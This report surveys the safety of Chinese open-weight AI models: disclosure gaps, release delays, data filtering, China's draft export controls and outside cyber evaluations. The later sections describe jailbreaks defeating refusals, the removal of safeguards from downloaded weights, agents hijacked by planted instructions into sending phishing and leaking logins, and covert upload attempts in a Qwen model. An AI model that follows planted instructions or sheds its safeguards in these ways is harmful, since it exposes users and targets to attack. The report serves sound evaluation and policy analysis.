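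In the table below, "partly published" means that a developer has disclosed something relevant without a proper test of its model, or has covered only part of the subject. The date after a published result is the document's date, and the date after "not found" is the last date the evidence covers. SemiAnalysis looked for tests in all three areas of severe danger together, so a developer marked "not found" could still have published a result in one of them. A dash means the evidence is too thin to decide either way.

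| Developer | Content safety | Resistance to misuse | Cyber | Biology and chemistry | Deception or loss of control | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Published (R1, September 2025) | Published (R1, September 2025) | Published (V4.1-Flash, September 2026) | Not found (September 2026) | Partly published: examples of cheating, no rates (September 2026) | Not found (June 2026) |
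| Alibaba | Partly published: scores for the filter (October 2025) | Not found for Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Not found for Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Not found for Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Partly published (June 2026) | Not found (June 2026) |
| Zhipu | Published (GLM-4.5, August 2025) | – | Partly published: list of flaws found, since withdrawn (2026) | Not found (September 2026) | Not found (September 2026) | Not found (June 2026) |
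| Moonshot | Published (K2, July 2025) | Published (K2, July 2025) | Published (K3.1 Pro, October 2026) | Partly published: refusals only (K2, July 2025) | Not found (September 2026) | Partly published: government test of K3 before the planned release of its weights (July 2026) |
| MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu | – | – | Not found (September 2026) | Not found (September 2026) | Not found (September 2026) | – |
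| Anthropic, for comparison | Published (Sonnet 4.5, September 2025) | Published (Sonnet 4.5, September 2025) | Published (Sonnet 4.5, September 2025) | Published (Sonnet 4.5, September 2025) | Published (Sonnet 4.5, September 2025) | Published (Sonnet 4.5, September 2025) |

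## How open-weight releases are held back or limited

A developer that finds its new model worryingly good at hacking can keep it on its own servers, delay releasing the weights while it adds safeguards, or train the model without some of the dangerous material. If it plans to publish the weights eventually, it has to consider which of these precautions will still work when other people run the model on their own computers.

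### What survives a download

If a criminal asks a hosted model to write an attack on a hospital's network, a filter may block the request or the model may refuse. If the model helps anyway, the developer can spot the activity in its logs, ban the account and correct the model for everyone. If the criminal runs a downloaded copy instead, the model's refusal is the only one of these safeguards left.

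| Safeguard | On the developer's servers | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and account bans | Work | Gone |
| Filters on requests and answers | Work | Gone, unless whoever runs the copy adds them |
| Later fixes | Reach every user at once | Reach only people who install the new version |
| Trained refusals | Work, though jailbreaks can defeat them | Present at first, but a skilled user can remove them |
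| Skills left out of training | Missing or weaker | Missing or weaker until somebody trains the model further |

Refusals are weak in a downloaded copy because training a model to refuse changes its responses without removing much of the information it learned. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 seemed potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. It added that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards even if it resists jailbreaks well. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model instead of working through the prompt, as a jailbreak must.

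Being unable to fix a released model matters for accidents as well as misuse. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the upload attempts Cohere found in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 test tasks. Other security companies reproduced the behaviour and thought a training accident more likely than a deliberate backdoor, though none ruled a backdoor out. Alibaba can correct the next version, but the fault stays in every copy that people don't replace. Taking the files down would not help much either, because copies would remain online, as Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out.

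The size of the newest models restores some control. Few people can run Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own machines, so many will use it through hosting companies, which can filter requests and ban customers. A developer can try to influence these companies through its licence. Zhipu's licence for GLM-5.3 provides for a security review of certain hosting companies whose revenue passes a threshold, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). Moonshot's conditions for Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Metro Libre describes them, are commercial. A host that earns more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the model's name.

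Zhipu's clause is the more useful of the two for safety because it covers the businesses through which most customers will use the model. It does not constrain criminal groups or governments that run the model on their own servers, and these users are also the most able to remove the model's refusals.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and immediately gave access to subscribers to its coding service, but it held back the weights for about two weeks to complete safety assessments and strengthen its safeguards. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Zhipu reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme. Selected security partners could work with the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is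 nearly as good at hacking*.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as its reason for delaying open weights (reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026). Chinese companies may have delayed models for safety without saying so, but a public explanation lets outsiders ask why the next model was not delayed too.

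Zhipu's own test results explain the caution. The table compares GLM-5.3 with its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and with Anthropic's Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* gives the figures for GLM-5.2.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
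|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed within two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed within six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Zhipu adjusted the time limits for the speed at which each model runs, so the hours are not real elapsed time.

The CyberGym score made headlines because an open-weight model had matched a restricted American one. But the test uses known flaws and gives the model a description of each. Diario TI's *Z.ai presenta GLM-5.3 y aplaza sus pesos por una revisión de seguridad* (2026) points out that a high score does not by itself show that a model can discover unknown flaws or break into real systems. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and checks for 16 abilities involved in turning a flaw into an attack. GLM-5.3 more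 than doubled its predecessor's score on that test but remained well behind Mythos 5.

Zhipu achieved these gains through more reinforcement learning, including practice at cyber tasks, on the same base model it had used for GLM-5.2, released in June. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another well-funded group could in principle have trained it in the same direction, though few have Zhipu's expertise and computing power. This limits what delaying a release can achieve, because the abilities that matter include those a model could gain through further training as well as those it has at release.

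Zhipu also worked with Chinese security teams to look for flaws in real software. After experts reviewed the findings and removed duplicates, the company reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. My Big Plunge reports that 1,097 of them were of medium to high severity, but Axios reports that more than 1,000 were critical or high. Only 53 were public when Zhipu announced the model. The company kept the others under embargo while it notified the affected projects, and it opened a public list to track each disclosure.

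This campaign is better evidence of practical skill than the CyberGym score, because the flaws were in software that people use. It is also a reason to hold back the weights for longer than two weeks. Anyone who downloaded them could use the model to search the same projects for flaws, and the volunteers who maintain much open-source software in their spare time may need more time to fix them. Zhipu offered to audit selected projects and give their maintainers access to its models, which should help those that accept.

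Zhipu described three layers of protection for GLM-5.3: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training still applies when people download the weights and run the model themselves. The trusted access programme does not cover those copies either, since it controls who can use the sensitive functions on Zhipu's servers. Zhipu conceded in its announcement on X that it would not be able to control how people used or modified the model after release.

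Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 on schedule, around 28 August. It had apparently not published the results of its safety tests by mid-September, when SemiAnalysis's survey ended. The survey might not have covered a narrower report on GLM-5.3's cyber safeguards, but no known public result explains why the model was safe enough to release after two weeks. Zhipu also did not apply the delay to every model. It published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash on the day it announced that model.

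Zhipu gave up little by delaying, because paying subscribers could use the model from the first day while people who wanted to run it for free had to wait. The safety reason could still be true, but the two-week delay is weak evidence of how long Zhipu would wait if a test went badly and customers were leaving.

Zhipu argued that openness would help defenders, since smaller security teams and open-source developers cannot get restricted tools such as Mythos. In at least one case that supports this argument, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after American models had declined to help, Axios reports. But hackers have also used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike cited by Ding and Anderson. These cases do not show whether defenders or attackers gain more from Chinese open-weight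 models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing data

Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning environments for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October 2026. According to The Indian Express, the company did not want its downloadable models to advance the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability.

Moonshot's internal test measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The restrictions on the released model lowered its score from 90.5% to 81.0%, doubling the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%.

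But an attacker can usually try again. If the released model failed purely by chance, a second attempt at each problem would leave 3.6% unsolved (0.19 × 0.19), fewer than the unrestricted model leaves after one attempt. In practice, the model will never solve some problems, so the real figure after two attempts is probably between 3.6% and 19%.

Moonshot's precautions removed only about a sixth of the new model's improvement over the previous model, Kimi K3, which scored 33 on the same test, according to Colville. The new model scored 48 points higher than Kimi K3 with the precautions and would have scored 57.5 points higher without them. The published version was also much stronger than GLM-5.3, which Zhipu had considered risky enough to delay. GLM-5.3 scored 57.1 on Moonshot's test, according to ITHome.

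Moonshot says better coding data improved the model's cyber skills even without the cyber data. This is plausible because a model that can trace how data moves through unfamiliar code, run the code and correct its own mistakes has most of the skills needed to find a security flaw. Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of cyber skills but won't stop it while general coding ability keeps improving. Filtering might work better for dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, such as how to modify a particular pathogen, but Moonshot's figures don't show whether it does.

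They also leave out how hard it would be to restore the missing skill. Removing refusals brings out an ability the model already has, but recovering the lost nine and a half points means teaching it something it lacks. That takes suitable training material and, for a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, a great deal of hardware. These requirements are a real obstacle for a small criminal group but a minor one for a state intelligence agency.

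Moonshot released the weights when it had promised, on 4 November according to Metro Libre and 5 November according to ITHome. Time zones may explain the difference. In independent tests, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the model had the highest cyber score of any open-weight model on the company's own benchmarks, which supports Moonshot's description of the model as strong. Colville reports that Artificial Analysis also found that the model, unlike Alibaba's Qwen, refused none of the questions on safety grounds.

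In that test, the reduced training data was the only safeguard that showed any effect inside the model. Nobody outside Moonshot can check how large that effect is, because only the company has the unrestricted version. Moonshot could let a body such as CAICT or UK AISI measure the effect by testing both versions on the company's premises. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

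Moonshot's promise about the "absolute frontier" sets an unusually loose limit, because the standard of comparison is the best models in the world, including those their makers consider too dangerous to offer freely. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3.1 Pro came within about three points of the score Zhipu had reported for Mythos 5. GPT-6 Astra had reached 100 by then, so Moonshot could release a model almost as capable as the restricted Mythos and still be far from the frontier. The rule therefore lets Moonshot release models with more hacking ability every time an American company improves its closed models.

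The best argument for the rule is that well-funded attackers already have other tools, so a model behind the frontier adds little to what they can do. This argument is weaker for attackers whom Anthropic or OpenAI would refuse to serve. For them, a new model should be compared with the best one they can already download, which on Moonshot's own test was DeepSeek's October model.

### The draft export controls

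The Chinese government also proposed rules for all of the companies. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they wanted to restrict or ban, 23 of them in AI. The public had until 15 November to comment. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the draft in detail.

A company would need a licence to export a large model's core technology, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model met any one of three thresholds. The table draws on an analysis by the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026).

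| Threshold | Chinese models that meet it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | None as of 20 October 2026; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ | Misses strong models trained with less computing power |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, two versions of Qwen3.8, and now Kimi K3.1 Pro | A developer can choose a smaller design |
| Among the world's top ten at the time of export | Uncertain | No official ranking; could count performance, usage, safety or training efficiency |

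The first threshold is irrelevant for now, since the largest Chinese training runs used about a fifth of that amount. The second covers the biggest models but misses some very capable smaller ones. GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, but Zhipu claims it performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its planned successor, with about 3 trillion, would fall under the rule, though the same report says it may not appear until 2027.

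The ranking test could cover almost any model, because whether a model counts as "top ten" depends on which list an official consults. Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, though it is comparatively small. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which ranks agents by how well they work for real users.

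The draft is stricter on cyber tools. It would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and evading detection if it passed certain performance thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting AI that helps people find vulnerabilities would require a licence if the AI exceeded set benchmarks. This requirement could affect models such as GLM-5.3, which are good at finding vulnerabilities but too small to meet the parameter threshold.

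#### Automatic licences

Restricted technology that a developer makes open source could qualify for an automatic licence. A ministry spokesperson suggested that a company could proceed as soon as it reported the export. China has used automatic licences for imported goods since 2004, and Colville notes that those usually take ten working days. A similar wait for model weights would be close to the delay that Zhipu chose for GLM-5.3. But the licences are reportedly meant to speed up exports, and the accounts of the draft don't mention any requirement that developers submit safety results to get one.

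The automatic route covers only restricted technology, so a model that met the definition of a banned cyber tool apparently could not use it. It is unclear when a general-purpose model would meet that definition. A model such as Kimi can write both attack code and tax software, so an official would have to decide whether it counts as "malicious-code generation technology".

The draft would exempt technology that has already entered the public domain. ChinaTalk warns that this gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the final rules arrive. If they did, the draft would temporarily shorten the time for safety tests, the opposite of its intended effect. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro during the comment period, but this is not evidence of haste, because it had already promised to release the weights by early November and kept to that date.

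Foreigners could keep using restricted models through an API or an app without a licence. A company that installed such a model on servers abroad would be exporting it. This distinction makes sense for safety, because a developer can monitor use through an API but not use of a copy. It also suits a government that wants foreign customers to depend on Chinese providers.

#### Registration and what followed

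One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on 16 October. It requires anyone exporting a listed technology to register first with the commerce ministry and state the recipient, the users and the intended use. The requirement covers licensing technology to foreign entities, which could include publishing weights under a licence that lets anyone in the world use them. ChinaTalk notes that the form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at open releases. No earlier revision of the list came with a temporary registration system, so the ministry may be collecting information before it decides what to license.

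Ding and Anderson still described the controls as a draft two days after the comment period closed. It is therefore unclear what the final text will say, when it will take effect, and whether officials have cleared any developer's model under the temporary system.

#### Safety or leverage

The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. It named attacks on infrastructure and government systems by criminals or other non-state groups as a particular risk, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). An opinion article, The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, argues that the draft makes more sense as a tool for control and leverage. It points to the restrictions on chip design and large computing clusters, which pose no obvious risk of misuse, and to the model thresholds,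 which are based more on size and success than on danger.

The evidence supports the critics on most of the list and the ministry on the cyber entries. A measured success rate at running malicious code is evidence of whether a model can help an attacker, but a high usage ranking is not. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, proposes basing the degree of openness on demonstrated safety and the risk in context. Under such a rule, a huge model with weak cyber skills could be released freely, while a small one with strong cyber skills would have to wait. The draft's three thresholds for frontier models would often have the opposite effect.

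### The debate in China

The draft followed months of discussion. In July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, though sources told Reuters that any limits might apply only to future models. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 about five weeks after that report. The timing does not prove a connection, but a company that expects regulation has a reason to show restraint beforehand.

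By August, Cheung and Wang thought a compromise was emerging (*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Developers would release basic models freely, frontier models would undergo a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. The October draft has a similar structure, but its middle tier is much weaker than they expected because it requires an automatic licence instead of a security review.

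China has strong reasons to continue releasing open-weight models. Cheung and Wang describe open weights as a response to the country's shortage of computing power. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that a company with few chips struggles to serve many users while training its next model, and an open release lets others run the model for users. The attention these releases attract also helps startups find investors.

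Webster, a China specialist at Stanford, doubts that fear of dissidents will make the government close the models. Running a strong model requires expensive hardware, and dissidents could reach a large Chinese audience only through platforms that verify identities and monitor posts. He thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen would be more likely to change officials' minds. Even then, they could require companies to remove data or add safeguards instead of banning open weights.

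He also suggests that officials may feel they have time. If leading Chinese open models trail American ones by about six months, as people in Silicon Valley commonly estimate, new dangers should appear in the United States first, and China can stop the next release. This strategy is reasonable for dangers that are visible as soon as a model appears, but it fails for those that people discover later, for example when somebody combines an old model with better tools, because the weights are already widely available by then. The warning time may also be shorter for hacking than for other dangers, given how close Kimi K3.1 Pro came to Mythos 5.

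In November, Premier Li Qiang praised open source at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen as a way for countries to share the benefits of AI. Meanwhile, a Chinese standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. If those rules specify tests or safeguards, they could help define the "appropriate" measures for open-source projects, which the AIIA commitments leave undefined.

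Some of the developers' scientists now talk about limits in similar terms. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do actual harm. Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before releasing it that month. At Wuzhen, a DeepSeek researcher acknowledged that open source could amplify AI's safety problems, but insisted that closed models carried risks too. The researcher said the company was exploring whether to restrict some of its models' capabilities. DeepSeek's decision will affect how effective other developers' restrictions are.

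## What British, American and independent evaluators found

Testers outside China have measured what Chinese models can do and, separately, how readily they help people who intend harm. A weak model that agrees to everything may be less dangerous than a strong one that usually refuses, especially if people can download the strong one and retrain it. Two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain, have published detailed results, and far more of these cover hacking than biological weapons or loss of control.

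### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, smaller GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and others it had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. DeepSeek had no clear price advantage either, since one of the American models cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

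CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The table shows the percentage of cyber tasks each model solved. In CVE-Bench, an agent tries to exploit known flaws in web applications, and Cybench uses exercises from hacking competitions.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
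|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Kimi scored highest of the open-weight models on CVE-Bench, well ahead of V3.1, but it did no better than V3.1 on Cybench, where gpt-oss led the open-weight models. The developers have since replaced all five models, so these results show how they compared in late 2025.

### Turning scores into months

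In 2026, CAISI began to describe Chinese models by how many months they trailed American ones. In April, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

To combine the results, CAISI adapted a method from school examinations, treating the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

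p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

Under the formula CAISI uses, a model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit the observed results and converts them to a points scale, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula predicts success rates of about 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5.

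V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of only two months. The disagreement comes largely from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro did well on many public tests, but on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, it solved only 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. A private test is harder to train for, but outsiders cannot check it. CAISI states that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

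The eight-month figure is an average, and results varied widely by subject. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solved an estimated 32% of a set of difficult hacking exercises, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI ran only some of those exercises on V4 Pro and estimated its results on the rest.

### The gap in hacking

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers DeepSeek V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen of the tasks suited a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with at least ten years' experience.

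GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that the institute measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 performed similarly to its American counterparts at all four difficulty levels, but the comparison is less certain at the expert level, which had only eight tasks.

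UK AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, from gaining a first foothold to stealing data, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest hacking models even when new.

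CAISI had reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, using different tasks. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability on par with that of Opus 4.6 and its overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The table lists the 2026 estimates, including one from September for GLM-5.3.

| Evaluator | Chinese model | What it measured | Closest American model | Approximate lag |
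|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
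| UK AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Network attack | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Leading American systems | 4 months |

UK AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. Both models lagged further behind in the network attack than on the short tasks. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track during a long task.

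The institute regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws in their systems before anyone can download an equally capable model. Four months leaves little time for an organisation that takes that long to install an important update.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. At developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. Repeated attempts help more when a model fails by chance than when it always gets stuck at the same step.

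### Kimi K3 before its weights came out

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a few days before the planned release of the model's weights. They called it preliminary because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a few of their tests.

On ExploitBench, a set of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The strongest American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

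| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Tasks in which the model ran its own code on the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The middle row matters most to a defender because an attacker who can run their own code on a target can take it over, while one who can only crash it is mostly a nuisance. Kimi K3 got closer than GLM-5.2 to running its own code on a target, but never succeeded. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the figure for GLM-5.2.

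On the simulated network, Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for two of the best closed models. It completed an average of 17 steps, about half the total, but TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so this represents less than half the work.

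The single success still matters in practice. If the true success rate is one in ten, someone who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). However, one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

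The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly on ExploitBench. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about hacking. Many other differences in training could also explain the result, and the tests do not show that any distillation took place. Moonshot's own figures for its next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, suggest that it closed much of the gap within three months.

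UK AISI said in July that it intended to run the same tests on Kimi K3 as on GLM-5.2 once Kimi K3's weights were public. As of 25 November 2026, its blog listed no post about those tests. UK AISI may have run them without publishing the results.

At least one independent researcher examined Kimi K3 after its release. The *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) examines misalignment, honesty, persuasion, refusals and dangerous knowledge, with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as comparisons. It covers both Moonshot's hosted service, with its filter and step-by-step reasoning switched on, and the published weights on another company's servers, with neither. Comparing the two shows how much a user's choice of service can matter, but it cannot isolate the effect of Moonshot's filter, because the reasoning setting also changed.

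### GLM-5.3 catches up with spring

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The institute warned in July that the lag it had measured for open-weight models could not be used to predict whether they would make the same jump. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Mythos Preview.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It called the model the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. On that estimate, the gap had not changed since GLM-5.2.

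Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3. According to the same article, the model developed working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the leading models had been much larger a few months before.

The security firm Irregular found a larger gap when it tested whole operations. It ran GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios, each requiring several dependent steps, and the model completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that in the successful runs, GLM-5.3 opened alternative routes through the simulated network, coordinated work on several machines and repaired its own tools when they failed.

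OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate Irregular assessment, and a closed model completed 12 of 12 in another evaluation. The scenarios were not identical, so these scores don't rank the models precisely, but the gap is too large for easier scenarios alone to explain. It fits UK AISI's finding that Chinese models lagged further behind in long attacks than in short tasks. A skilled criminal could partly make up for that weakness by planning the operation and giving the model one step at a time.

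### What the safeguards stopped

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek found the largest difference between Chinese and American safeguards. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own machines (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). Its tests therefore did not include the filter on DeepSeek's own service, which had improved R1's results in the company's tests. The 94% figure applies to people who host the model themselves, and users of DeepSeek's app might have seen more refusals.

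GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. CAISI gave it 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, and it refused most of them even when the testers added the most effective public jailbreak they had. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build working exploits. Security researchers do such work legitimately, so a developer whose model refused all of it would lose honest customers. CAISI tested the American models on the same tasks with their public safeguards switched on.

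The later tests leave little doubt about exploit work:

- UK AISI reported that safeguards barely got in the way of its tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but this did not prevent the institute from completing its evaluation.
- Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or the simulated network attack.
- GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, two months after Zhipu had delayed its weights to strengthen safeguards.

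Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They found that the same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product and knows its own defences better than anyone, so its comparison with Claude needs independent confirmation. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 separately and met no refusals, which makes Anthropic's finding about that model easier to believe.

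Closed models are not impregnable either. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated method that produces jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

#### Questions about biology

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology. The model answered fewer than the other Chinese models tested, but many more than the American ones, and in greater detail. CAISI scored how fully the model complied, not whether its answers were correct. The result is evidence of weak refusals, but it doesn't show how much the answers would help someone make a weapon.

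Filtering dangerous biology out of training data might work better than relying on refusals. In October 2026, UK AISI tested filtering on open-weight protein models, which are specialised research tools rather than chatbots. It found the filtering effective and selective, but the effect may not last if someone trains the model further.

#### Hijacked agents

Safeguards also protect users from agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or document and the agent reading it follows them instead of the user's. In CAISI's 2025 test, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

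None of the public attacks in CAISI's collection hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist them longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones. This protection is more likely than refusals to last in a downloaded copy, because criminals have good reason to remove a model's refusals, while few people who run an agent want to make it easier for strangers to hijack.

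### Censorship by language

CAISI counts political censorship among the risks of Chinese models. In September 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested.

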